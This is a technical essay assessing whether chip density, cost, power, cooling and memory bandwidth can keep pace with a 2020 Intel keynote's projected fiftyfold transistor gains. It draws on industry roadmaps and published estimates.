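By 2025, the industry had partly carried out the first two steps. Intel's 2020 forecast that nanowires would be in volume production within five years was about right, since TSMC scheduled volume production of N2 for 2025. According to Koduri's slide, the two steps together should have made logic six times as dense as in Intel's 10nm process.

The table compares Mistry's figure for the 10nm process with estimates by TechInsights analysts, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. The estimates are for the densest standard cells each process offers.

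| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Multiple of Intel 10nm |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 10nm | 101 | 1 |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 | 2.3 |
| Intel 18A | 238 | 2.4 |
| TSMC N2 | 313 | 3.1 |

So Intel itself achieved less than half of the planned sixfold gain. The densest process in the table needed nanosheets to reach roughly the threefold gain that Keller expected from the first step alone.

Even this may be an overestimate. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) cites an unconfirmed figure of 236 million for N2, a quarter below the TechInsights estimate. On that figure, TSMC's process would be 2.3 times as dense as Intel's 10nm and no denser than 18A. Estimates made by different methods can evidently differ by more than one generation's improvement in density.

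TSMC's own advances from N5, its 5nm process, were modest. According to James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, N3 placed gates 6nm closer together than N5 did. N2 then increased density by a factor of at least 1.15.

Measured over the five years from the keynote, an increase of 2.4 to 3.1 times corresponds to a doubling every three to four years. Even that rate overstates the trend, because Intel's 10nm process was not new in 2020. Mistry had announced that manufacturing would start in 2017.

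### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

These figures are for logic only. Much of a processor's area is on-chip memory (SRAM), which has shrunk far less.

Intel's smallest memory cell, which stores one bit, shrank from 0.0312 square micrometres in its 10nm process to 0.021 in 18A, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*. That made memory 1.5 times denser, while logic became 2.4 times denser. James notes that TSMC's memory cells were no smaller in N3E, the cheaper version of N3, than in N5, the generation before.

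A memory cell of 0.021 square micrometres holds six transistors, which is 286 million per square millimetre. Samuel Moore cited the same density in 2020 for a block of TSMC memory. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives the same cell size for the densest memory blocks of both 18A and N2, at 38.1 million bits per square millimetre. Van Gerven cites a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres as TSMC's claim for N2. But a memory block also contains circuits for reading and writing, so a smaller cell doesn't shrink the whole block by as much. A 2nm memory block that TSMC prepared for the 2026 VLSI Symposium stores 37.4 million bits per square millimetre, slightly fewer than the 2025 record, though TSMC designed it to save energy.

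Memory cells are hard to shrink partly because they already consist of just six minimum-sized transistors, so the layout changes that helped logic, such as fewer fins and tighter borders between cells, can remove little more. Memory cells are also sensitive to small random differences between transistors. Holt explained that these differences determine the lowest voltage at which the cells still work.

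Another kind of memory might fit more bits into the same area. TSMC has tested DRAM, which can store a bit with a single transistor and a capacitor, in a layer above the logic. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the test block reached 63.7 million bits per square millimetre, about 1.7 times the density of TSMC's 2nm SRAM block. The project is at an early stage, and TSMC has given no date for production.

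Because memory density has stalled, a whole chip gains less density than its logic does. When TSMC gives a single density figure for a chip, it assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and barely shrink. Suppose a chip made in Intel's 10nm process divides its area this way. If its logic became 2.4 times as dense and its SRAM 1.5 times as dense, with the analog part unchanged, the same design would need 61% of its old area, making it 1.6 times as dense overall.

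If logic became 12 times as dense, with memory and analog circuits as in the first case, the whole chip would still be only 2.3 times as dense. Koduri's twelvefold gain could apply to a whole chip only if its memory shrank along with its logic. CFETs might help, since Liao and colleagues expect a gain of 1.5 to 2 times for SRAM cells too.

### When the roadmaps expect each step

The companies plan to keep using nanosheets for the rest of the decade. TSMC now names its processes after ångströms, which are tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for "1.4nm", but these names are labels too. The table combines TSMC's plans, listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), with imec's expectations for the industry after that.

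| Process | Transistor | Volume production | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Nanosheet, power from the back | 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10 times N2P (whole chip) |
| N2U | Nanosheet | 2028 | 1.02 to 1.03 times N2P (logic) |
| A14 | Second-generation nanosheet | 2028 | 1.23 times N2 (logic) |
| A13 | Second-generation nanosheet | 2029 | 1.06 times A14 (logic) |
| A12 | Second-generation nanosheet, power from the back | 2029 | Not announced |
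| A10 (imec) | Last nanosheet generation | About 2031 | Not announced |
| A7 (imec) | First CFET generation | By 2034 | Not announced |

N2P is an improved version of N2. TSMC's engineers said A16 would enter mass production in the last quarter of 2026, but its deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said in April that the process would be ready in 2026 and that customers would not need it in volume until 2027. A13, which TSMC (2026) announced the same day, is a shrunken version of A14 that takes up 6% less area. TSMC's plans through 2029 do not include a CFET. *TSMC Describes Technology Innovation Beyond A14* (Gianfagna, 2025) reports that TSMC's research chief, Yuh-Jier Mii, presented the CFET as a candidate for the period after A14.

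Intel's schedule is similar. Tom's Hardware expects Intel's next process, 14A, to ramp up at about the same time as TSMC's A14, around 2029. The improved version of 18A that Intel announced for the 2026 VLSI Symposium is 9% faster at the same power, but it keeps the original's design rules, so it doesn't increase density. In the abstract of a keynote for December 2026, published by IEDM, the head of Intel's manufacturing business says CFETs have "the potential to reshape the industry", but Intel hasn't given a date for them.

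imec is the most specific about CFETs. It plans to fill the years before them with the forksheet, a nanosheet transistor with an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that the first design worried chip makers because the gate covered only three sides of each channel, so imec moved the wall to the edge of the cell. CFETs would follow at A7. Wccftech dates this first CFET process to 2034 at the latest, with A5 by 2036 and A3 by 2040, and mentions density gains of up to 80% as the technology matures.

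An earlier roadmap shows how such dates can slip. SemiWiki's list of future processes had FinFETs with a gate pitch of 45nm at the "5nm" node, then nanowires at 37nm, then CFETs at the same pitch. imec now expects a gate pitch of 45nm at A14, in 2028, and 42nm at A10. In imec's plan, pitches keep shrinking slightly after 2029, the end point in Gargini's 2020 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), but from larger values than SemiWiki listed.

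imec's figures for A14 also allow a direct comparison with Intel's 10nm process, free of the disagreement over N2. With a cell height of 115nm and a gate pitch of 45nm, a NAND gate that is still three gate pitches wide would hold 258 million transistors per square millimetre. That is 2.8 times the 91 million of Intel's 10nm process, eight years after the keynote.

These dates are unlikely to move earlier. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new process and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years (TrendForce, 2026). A CFET process that began development this year would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033, about when imec expects it.

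Logic may still become twelve times denser. TSMC's 1.23-fold gain for A14 would make its logic 2.9 or 3.8 times as dense as Intel's 10nm process, depending on which estimate for N2 is right. If A10, A5 and A3 each repeated that gain and CFETs added a factor of 1.5 to 2 at A7, logic would be 8 to 14 times as dense as in that Intel process by about 2040, some twenty years after Koduri's talk.

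## What do stacked wafers and dies add?

The last two steps of Koduri's path, wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer stacking, would each double the density. Bonding two wafers puts two layers of transistors above each square millimetre of footprint. For die-to-wafer stacking to double that again, each die placed on top must also have two layers, so the chip would have four.

Shrinking transistors fits more of them onto the same area of silicon. A wafer usually costs more to process in a newer generation, but each transistor gets cheaper as long as the wafer's cost rises proportionally less than its density. Stacking puts more silicon on the same footprint, and the factory has to print, etch and test every layer. A four-layer chip has four times the transistor density of a single-layer chip, but its transistors are no cheaper because the chip costs roughly four times as much, plus the cost of bonding.

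A stack has shorter wires than a flat chip with the same number of transistors. Keller compared it with a tall building, whose rooms are closer together than if they were all on one floor. Liu and Wong, in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, put the largest chip that lithography machines can print at about 800 square millimetres. On a square chip of that size, a signal that follows the grid of wires between opposite corners travels about 57mm. If the same circuits filled four layers of 200 square millimetres each, the longest trip would be about 28mm plus the very short distance between layers. Shorter wires save time and energy, but only if there are enough connections between the layers.

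### Hybrid bonding

Chip makers have traditionally joined stacked dies with microbumps, small beads of solder that need space around them because they collapse when they melt. Hybrid bonding replaces the beads with flat copper pads. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes the process.

A machine first polishes both surfaces until their height varies by no more than about 0.2nm, roughly the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Most of each surface is an insulator, and the copper pads sit a few nanometres below it. When the two pieces touch, the weak short-range attraction between molecules makes the insulators stick together. The factory then heats the stack to between 200 and 300°C, and the copper expands until the pads meet and join. Dust is a serious problem because even a particle less than a micrometre across holds the surfaces apart and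 disconnects many pads at once.

The number of connections depends on the pitch, the distance from one pad to the next. A square grid with a pitch of *p* micrometres has (1000 ÷ *p*)² connections per square millimetre. Koduri's example of the older method was Lakefield, an Intel processor with solder bumps at a pitch of 50 micrometres, or 400 per square millimetre. Hybrid bonding at 10 micrometres would give 10,000. In his slides, the energy needed to move one bit between layers also fell from 0.15 picojoules to less than 0.05.

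The table applies the formula to the pitches that companies have since reached or announced.

| Connection | Pitch (micrometres) | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps, Intel Lakefield | 50 | 400 |
| Hybrid bonding in Koduri's keynote | 10 | 10,000 |
| TSMC in 2023, Intel in 2026 | 9 | 12,300 |
| TSMC in 2025 | 6 | 27,800 |
| TSMC, planned for 2029 | 4.5 | 49,400 |
| Intel's planned second generation | 3 | 111,000 |

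Hybrid bonding has therefore kept up with the keynote much better than the transistors have, but its progress has since slowed. AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress* shows an earlier TSMC roadmap with a pitch of 4.5 micrometres in 2026 and 3 in 2027. TSMC now expects to reach 4.5 micrometres in 2029, three years later than planned.

Two layers have the same transistor density whether they are joined by solder or by hybrid bonding, but a finer pitch lets a designer divide a circuit more finely between them. At the density that TechInsights estimated for TSMC's N2 process, about 25,000 transistors fit into the area of one connection at a 9-micrometre pitch. This pitch is fine enough to link a processor core to a block of memory, but much too coarse to link individual logic gates. At 3 micrometres, the figure drops to about 2,800 transistors. Intel (2022) described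 connections at this pitch as about as dense as those between the parts of a single chip.

Connections are also harder to make in a stack of four than in a stack of two. A die's transistors and wires are all near one surface, its face. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* reports that two dies bonded face to face can exchange about 14,000 signals per square millimetre. If one die is bonded by its back instead, the signals must pass through its silicon in copper-filled holes, and the chip designer Broadcom gets only about 1,500 per square millimetre in a real design. Only two layers can meet face to face, so a four-layer stack needs at least one joint through the silicon. The holes also take up room that transistors could have used, so Koduri's factor of four slightly overestimates even the gain in density.

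### What happens to the bad dies

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the factory aligns and bonds two whole wafers, then cuts them up. This is fast and precise, but the dies on both wafers must be the same size. Some dies on every wafer are also defective, and each one ruins the pair it ends up in. In die-to-wafer bonding, the factory cuts one wafer into dies and tests them first, then bonds only the good ones to the other wafer.

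Suppose 90% of the dies on each wafer work and bonding never fails. If a factory bonds two wafers blindly, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pairs work. With four wafers, 66% of the stacks work. The table shows how many dies the factory must make, on average, for each working four-layer stack.

| Method | Dies made per working stack |
|---|---|
| Bond four wafers blindly | 6.1 |
| Bond wafers in pairs, then stack only working pairs | 4.9 |
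| Test every die and stack only working ones | 4.4 |

Koduri's order, wafers first and dies second, is the middle row. It wastes about 11% more silicon than testing every die, compared with 37% more for blind bonding. The extra waste grows quickly when a manufacturing process is new and yields are poor. If 70% of dies are good, only 24% of blindly bonded four-layer stacks would work.

If defects fall at random, a single flat die with four times the area also has a 66% chance of having none, so even stacking untested dies wastes no more silicon than making one large die. Stacking tested dies wastes less, but a company can get the same saving by placing small tested dies side by side in one package.

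Testing dies first means placing them one at a time, which is slower and less precise than bonding whole wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, current machines place 1,600 to 2,000 dies an hour. A standard 300mm wafer has room for roughly 600 dies of 100 square millimetres, so filling it takes about 20 minutes, whereas two whole wafers need aligning only once. The best pitch that researchers showed at a packaging conference in May 2026 was 1 micrometre for die-to-wafer bonding and 0.2 for wafer-to-wafer. At 0.2 micrometres there would be one connection for every dozen or so transistors, enough to divide even small circuits between layers. But that pitch requires bonding whole wafers, so manufacturers can't remove the bad dies first.

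### What companies have stacked

Most stacked processors on the market combine computing circuits with something simpler.

| Product | What the layers contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen X3D | Processor cores and extra cache | On sale |
| AMD MI300A | Nine compute dies on four dies for cache and data traffic | On sale |
| Intel Clearwater Forest | Compute dies on base dies that connect them | Shipping since the first half of 2026 |
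| Fujitsu Monaka | Four dies with 144 cores in total, on memory dies | Volume production planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia Feynman | Several GPU dies | Planned for 2028 |

Chipmakers usually stack logic with cache, the fast memory close to a processor's cores, because cache produces little heat. Heat is also why Fujitsu and Broadcom, which are developing Monaka together, chose not to stack logic on logic. They are also cautious about the bonding and use a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC already offers 6.

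Stacking memory can also save money, because the memory can be made on an older process than the cores. On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, so it gains little from an expensive new process. Monaka's cores use TSMC's N2, while the memory below them uses the older N5. Koduri used a slide in 2020 to argue that no single manufacturing process is best for every kind of circuit.

Adding a second layer less than doubles logic density when the lower die uses an older process. TSMC currently offers to stack dies made in N3P, a 3nm process, on dies made in N4, a version of its 5nm generation. Kevin Zhang of TSMC explained that a lower die with holes through it takes longer to develop. The company expects to stack N2P on N2P by 2028 and A14 on A14 in 2029, only a year after A14 enters production. TSMC says the A14 stack will have 1.8 times the connection density of an N2 stack, which is what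 reducing the pitch from 6 to 4.5 micrometres would produce.

Some stacks improve performance without adding computing transistors or raising transistor density. SemiAnalysis reports that Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, used hybrid bonding to attach many capacitors to its processor. These smoothed the power supply, which let the clock run 40% faster without a large increase in power use.

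Memory makers stack far more layers than logic makers do. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to AI processors is a stack of memory dies, now up to 16 high. Many people in the industry expected HBM to become the largest market for hybrid bonding. Then in January 2026 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the maximum height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres. The extra room lets manufacturers build 16 layers with solder, which is cheaper than hybrid bonding and which they evidently prefer when it is good enough. The adoption of hybrid bonding in HBM has slipped to somewhere between 2027 and the end of the decade.

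Nvidia's Feynman could be the first mass-produced AI processor with compute stacked on compute. According to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang confirmed in March 2026 that Feynman would stack GPU dies, but Nvidia has not explained how it will cool the lower ones. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) expect Feynman to use hybrid bonding and TSMC's A16 process, and note that little else is known. Nvidia has not published the layout, so much of the lower layer may hold memory and carry data traffic, as in AMD's MI300A.

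If Feynman does have two full layers of compute in 2028, it will provide one of Koduri's two doublings, eight years after the keynote. None of the logic products in the table has the four layers his path requires. Production is growing, though. TrendForce cites supply-chain reports that TSMC planned capacity to bond 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by 2026, up from the few thousand Tom's Hardware gives for 2024.

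### Does the cost per transistor still fall?

Keller anticipated the objection that stacking costs more because it needs more wafers and more processing. He told his Berkeley audience that chip manufacturers had warned him for thirty years that wafers would soon become too expensive for the cost per transistor to keep falling, and that this had "never ever happened". He argued that new processes start out complicated and that engineers simplify them once they are making chips in large numbers. His example was TSMC's 16nm process, which the company radically simplified in a later version.

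For most of the industry's history he was right. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30% a year while each new process doubled transistor density. At that rate, a dollar buys three to six times as many transistors after five years.

But by some estimates, the cost per transistor had already stopped falling when Keller spoke in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found it had been flat since TSMC began mass production at 28nm in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach had reached the same conclusion in 2014, although he runs a company that develops 3D chips and so had an interest in showing that shrinking transistors no longer cut costs. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* adds that 5nm and 3nm chips cost slightly more per transistor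 than 28nm ones on Google's figures, but questions whether this is correct.

Chip makers rarely disclose what a wafer costs them, so outsiders rely on models and on the prices customers pay. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of Arm warned that the early graphs of rising costs all came from one consultancy's report, which used a model. Shah's analysis came later and may rest on better data. But Google pays other companies to manufacture its chips, so its costs include their profit, whereas Keller worked for a company with its own factories. The cost of making a transistor could have fallen even if the price Google pays did not.

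Figures from Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger suggest that the cost per transistor is still falling, but more slowly. In EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*, he says that a modern factory costs about $20 billion, up from $10 billion seven or eight years earlier, and that transistor numbers now double roughly every three years. If both factories process the same number of wafers, the cost of the building and its machines has risen by about 10% a year and the number of transistors per wafer by about 26%, so the factory's cost per transistor would still fall by about 13% a year. This rough estimate leaves out materials, labour and design, and a newer factory may process fewer wafers.

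With recent processes, a smaller rise in wafer prices is also enough to make each transistor more expensive. When density doubled, a wafer could cost up to twice as much without raising the cost per transistor. If N2 increases density by only the promised minimum of 1.15 times, each transistor becomes more expensive once the wafer price rises by more than 15%. On balance, buyers of the newest chips have probably seen little or no fall in the cost per transistor since 2012. The failed warnings Keller cites are a reason to doubt any claim that costs can never fall again, but they don't show that costs were falling in 2019.

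Koduri's best precedent for cheap stacking is flash memory, which is used in phones and memory cards. Its makers first stacked up to 16 finished dies, and later built the memory cells themselves in layers, 128 of them by the time of his talk. These layers are cheap because the factory makes many of them together, cutting each hole through a whole pile of layers at once. Bonded wafers don't have this advantage because each one goes through the factory separately. In this respect, the stacked transistors of a CFET are closer to flash than his last two steps are.

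### Performance per dollar

If every layer of a four-layer stack does as much work as a single-layer chip, the stack delivers four times the performance and uses four times the silicon. If the factory tests every die, performance per dollar of silicon is unchanged, excluding the cost of bonding. It falls to 0.9 times the single-layer value with Koduri's order and to 0.73 times with blind bonding.

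Stacking improves on this when the layers differ. In TSMC's standard mix, logic takes up half of the chip. A designer could keep the logic on the newest process and move everything else to a lower die on an older one. The footprint would halve, so density would double with no additional transistors. If the older process cost half as much per square millimetre and the circuits on it stayed the same size, the silicon would cost 25% less and performance per dollar would be 1.33 times as high. Bonding would reduce that gain. The designer can make this move only once, and it doesn't provide the extra computing power that a fourfold increase in density seems to imply.

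A buyer also pays for the rest of the machine. If the processor's silicon accounted for a quarter of a server's price, quadrupling the silicon would raise the total price by 75%. If performance also quadrupled, performance per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.3. But a processor that does four times as much work also needs more memory, power and cooling. If spending on those had to grow in proportion, the gain would disappear. Placing dies side by side would offer much the same gain, so only part of it is due to stacking.

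The fourfold gain from stacking therefore adds little performance per dollar. Identical layers add none, and a factor of about 1.3 looks generous for layers that differ. Per dollar, Koduri's 48-fold gain falls to about 12-fold, the product of his first three steps, and even that assumes a wafer of much denser transistors costs no more than one from Intel's 10nm process. If Shah is right that each new process costs as much per transistor as the last, the twelvefold gain disappears too, except for any improvement in speed and energy efficiency from the newer transistors.

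## Can fifty times more transistors be powered, cooled and supplied with data?

The chip at the end of Koduri's path would have 48 times as many transistors on the same footprint. It would do 48 times as much work only if the new transistors switched as often as the old ones. Running them that way takes electricity, produces heat and requires a much faster supply of data.

### The power needed to switch transistors

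A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Its gate and the wires attached to it store electric charge, and the amount they store per volt is their capacitance. When a signal goes up and comes back down, the chip fills this capacitance from the power supply and then empties it. Each round trip costs the capacitance times the square of the voltage, and all of that energy turns into heat. The switching power of a whole chip is therefore:

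power = activity × number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts activity, the share of transistors that switch in any one clock cycle, at about 10% for typical chips. It lists Nvidia's H100 as having 80 billion transistors, a 1.83-gigahertz clock and a power draw of 700 watts. At 10% activity, about 8 billion of those transistors switch in each cycle. If switching accounts for all the power, each switch uses about 48 attojoules (48 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules).

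If a 400-watt chip had 48 times as many transistors and nothing else changed, it would draw 19.2 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues use, five years of electricity would cost about $84,000, nearly three times the $30,000 an H100 sold for in 2023.

Lowering the voltage helps most because power depends on its square. A reduction from 0.75 to 0.5 volts cuts the chip's power by a factor of 2.25, to 8.5 kilowatts. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical transistors need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 drive enough current. Even 0.5 volts may be optimistic, since the industry's 2022 roadmap projects 0.6, which would cut power by a factor of only 1.6. Transistors also switch more slowly at a lower voltage.

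Power would have to fall by a further factor of 21 to get from 8.5 kilowatts back to 400 watts. Lower capacitance could provide some of that reduction, since smaller transistors and shorter wires store less charge. Koduri's first three steps would make circuits twelve times denser. If they did this by shrinking every length equally, lengths would fall by a factor of 3.5, and capacitance by about the same factor. This estimate is generous, because the third step puts one transistor on top of another without making either smaller. The last two steps, which stack finished silicon, shorten some of the long wires but don't change the transistors.

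With the full saving in capacitance, the chip would draw about 2.5 kilowatts, about six times the original 400 watts. Running it at a sixth of the original clock speed would bring it back to 400 watts, and it would then do about 7.8 times as much work as the original. This gain matches the reduction in energy per switch (2.25 × 3.5), because at constant power a chip can do more work only if each operation uses less energy, however many transistors it has.

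Koduri raised the subject of power in a slide titled "What about Power?", which lists voltage scaling, capacitance scaling, new packaging, frequency scaling and new architectures as remedies. The slide has a single label, "50x", and a note that the chart is for illustration only. He gave no figure for any individual remedy.

If the five remedies contributed equally, each would have to reduce power by a factor of about 2.2. For voltage, this means going from 0.75 to about 0.5 volts, the practical minimum that Ho and colleagues cite. Lower capacitance could plausibly save its share too. But slowing the clock by a factor of 2.2 also slows the chip's work by that factor, so the chip would end up 22 times as fast instead of 48. Packaging can save energy on connections between chips, and a better architecture can do the same task with fewer switches. How much these two save depends on the program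 being run, which may be why the slide has no numbers.

### Dark silicon

Alternatively, a designer can keep the clock at full speed and leave most of the chip switched off. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the transistors that must stay off. In the example, about one transistor in six could be in normal use at any time. Without the saving in capacitance, it would be one in 21.

Dark silicon can still be useful. A cache is a good place for transistors that rarely switch, because a processor reads only a small part of it in each cycle. Designers can also add specialised circuits that each do one job efficiently and are otherwise off, such as a phone chip's video decoder. Shalf cites a count of these circuits in Apple's phone chips, which rose from about 22 in the sixth generation to well over 40 in the eleventh. A phone with more of them does more kinds of work efficiently, but no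 single program can use all of them at once.

This is less helpful for AI chips. Most of their computing power comes from large arrays of identical multipliers that should all run at the same time, so leaving five out of six dark would lose most of their benefit.

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors leaking 10 billionths of an ampere each would waste 520 watts, so 48 times as many would waste 25 kilowatts. FinFETs leak far less. At the leakage figure the same paper uses for them, 80 billion would waste about a hundredth of a watt. That figure comes from a transistor designed for ultra-low-power use, and those in fast processors probably leak considerably more. Still, leakage looks like a smaller obstacle than switching power, provided chip makers don't lower the threshold voltage to regain speed.

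### Getting heat out of a stack

Heat leaves a chip through its surface. A 400-watt chip of 800 square millimetres gives off 50 watts per square centimetre. If four such chips were stacked, 200 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre. Heat from the layer furthest from the cooler would also have to pass through the other three and the insulating material between them.

imec has simulated a milder case, in which only one layer does the computing. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes the study. The researchers modelled a GPU with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory on top of it, each twelve dies high, and a cooler above the memory. They based the GPU's power use on realistic AI training. The hottest point of the GPU reached 141.7°C, too hot for both the GPU and the memory. With the memory beside the GPU,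 as in today's products, and the same cooling, it reached only 69.1°C.

To cool the stack, the researchers then merged memory stacks, improved heat flow through the silicon and added cooling from below. They also halved the GPU's clock speed, which lowered the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C and slowed AI training steps by 28%. Together, these measures brought the peak down to 70.8°C, about the same as in the side-by-side design.

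So heat doesn't rule out stacking memory on a processor, at least in a simulation. According to imec, the stacked package still outperformed the side-by-side one because it did more work in a given area. But each GPU trained more slowly at the lower clock speed, which matters to customers who buy GPUs by the unit. Koduri's four layers would be harder to cool than imec's design because all of them would contain logic.

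Some of the changes that make logic denser also make it harder to cool. imec (2025) estimates that moving the power wires to the back of the wafer, as Intel does in 18A, could raise temperatures by about 14°C because heat then spreads sideways less easily. imec also suggests splitting logic into two layers, one optimised for density and the other for driving strong signals, which might lower the power density.

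### Keller's millionfold

Keller had often heard that power would end progress, and he answered with an example. In the late 1990s, when he worked on processors at Digital Equipment, the makers of a supercomputer for Cray planned on one megawatt per teraflop. They hoped to improve on that by a factor of 10 to 100, which seemed hard. By 2019, he said, the industry had just passed one watt per teraflop, a millionfold improvement in 20 years.

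Keller's own example of spectacular progress, a millionfold improvement in 20 years, is almost exactly a doubling every year. At that rate, five years of progress gives 10^(6 × 5/20), or about 32x, which is short of a thousandfold by a factor of about 31.

The millionfold figure probably also includes a change of number format. Keller didn't specify a format, but supercomputers of the 1990s mostly used 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work, and no processor in 2019 came near a 64-bit teraflop per watt. A slide in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing* (Shalf, 2025) lists Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2019, at 200 petaflops and 13 megawatts. The whole machine therefore used 65 watts per teraflop of 64-bit arithmetic. Going from a megawatt to 65 watts per teraflop is an improvement of about 15,000-fold in 20 years, or 11-fold every five years.

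Part of that progress came while Dennard scaling still worked. According to Epoch AI, performance per watt has more recently doubled every two to three years, which is slower than in either version of Keller's history.

His argument is much stronger when applied to the density path over its intended decade. For 48 times the transistors to do 48 times the work at constant power, each operation must use one forty-eighth of the energy. At Keller's pace, efficiency would improve a thousandfold in ten years, far more than necessary. The Summit comparison gives about 124x, which is also enough. Doubling every two years gives 32x and doubling every three years only 10x, both too little. If recent trends continue, power would limit even the ten-year version.

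Keller also conceded that chips were reaching the limit of how much heat can flow through a square centimetre of silicon just as engineers had learned to stack them properly, which he found almost ironic. He was confident that engineers had plenty of tricks for dealing with the heat, but didn't describe them.

### The memory wall

Arithmetic circuits also need data to work on. Suppose a processor handles one item of data per clock cycle, and a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, the main memory. DRAM then has to deliver one item every five cycles. If it takes any longer, DRAM alone sets the speed of the program and faster arithmetic makes no difference. Engineers call this limit the memory wall, and *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) uses this example to explain it.

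Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. *AI and Memory Wall* compares the two over 20 years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) covers Nvidia's GPUs from 2012 to 2022, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Nvidia's A100 with the B200, released two generations later.

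| Comparison | Growth in peak arithmetic | Growth in memory bandwidth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware and DRAM, 20 years | 60,000x | 100x | 600 |
| Nvidia GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic, 2012 to 2022 | 80x | 17x | 4.7 |
| Nvidia A100 to B200 in 16-bit arithmetic | 7x | 4x | 1.8 |

The 20-year comparison probably shows a wide gap because it includes the move from general processors to AI chips with shorter number formats. It also uses DRAM in general, while the best GPUs have high-bandwidth memory. The other two comparisons keep the number format fixed and show a much smaller gap, though it still widens. Connections between chips have improved least, with a 30-fold gain in 20 years according to *AI and Memory Wall*.

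The effect on a program depends on how much of its time it spends waiting for memory. The table below combines the 17-fold growth in bandwidth per decade, or about 4.1x in five years, with the two gains in arithmetic from Koduri's talk. It assumes the chip can't fetch data and calculate at the same time.

| Time the program now spends waiting for memory | 48x arithmetic and 17x bandwidth (ten years) | 1,000x arithmetic and 4.1x bandwidth (five years) |
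|---|---|---|
| None | 48x faster | 1,000x faster |
| 10% | 41x | 40x |
| 50% | 25x | 8x |
| All | 17x | 4.1x |

The ten-year path remains fairly plausible despite the memory wall, but the wall would prevent a thousandfold speedup in five years. A program that waits for memory only a tenth of the time would become just 40 times as fast. Better software can reduce the waiting by fetching data early and reusing it more before discarding it, but even a program that waits only 1% of the time would speed up by less than 300x.

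Moving data takes energy as well as time. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) for fetching one bit from DRAM. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as 530 operations. A program that performed a hundred operations on each number it fetched would still use about 84% of its energy for fetching.

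Shalf attributes the problem to wires. A transistor needs less energy as it shrinks, but a wire doesn't become more efficient, so moving data is starting to take more energy than computing with it. Shrinking a circuit shortens the wires inside it, but a wire that crosses the whole chip stays as long as before, because chips have stayed about the same size. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed either. Ho and colleagues found that it was about 2 picofarads in every industry roadmap between 2007 and 2022.

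Koduri estimated in his slides that AI would need memory 5 to 10 times more power-efficient than high-bandwidth memory. His bandwidth chart goes up to 25 terabytes per second. At 5 picojoules per bit, supplying 20 terabytes per second takes 800 watts, more than an entire H100 draws.

He called for memory with ten times the capacity and bandwidth, a tenth of the latency (the delay before data arrives) and a tenth of the power. His next slide gives a target of less than 0.5 picojoules per bit, which would cut the 800 watts to 80 at the same bandwidth. The two slides are consistent if "10x lower power" means power per bit. In that case, memory with ten times the bandwidth would draw as much power as before.

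Koduri didn't say which technology would increase bandwidth tenfold. The slide with the targets lists only "new memory?" and a note that it would sit very close to the processor. Even if someone had built it, a tenfold increase would have been only about a fifth of the 48-fold growth in arithmetic, and a hundredth of a thousandfold increase.

Memory capacity has also been hard to increase. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports that DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but the next quadrupling after the 8-gigabit die of 2014 will take more than ten years. The same paper finds that high-bandwidth memory has become more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary DRAM has become cheaper. Prices for all types of memory surged in 2026, but the paper forecasts that the prices of these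 two will keep diverging in the long run.

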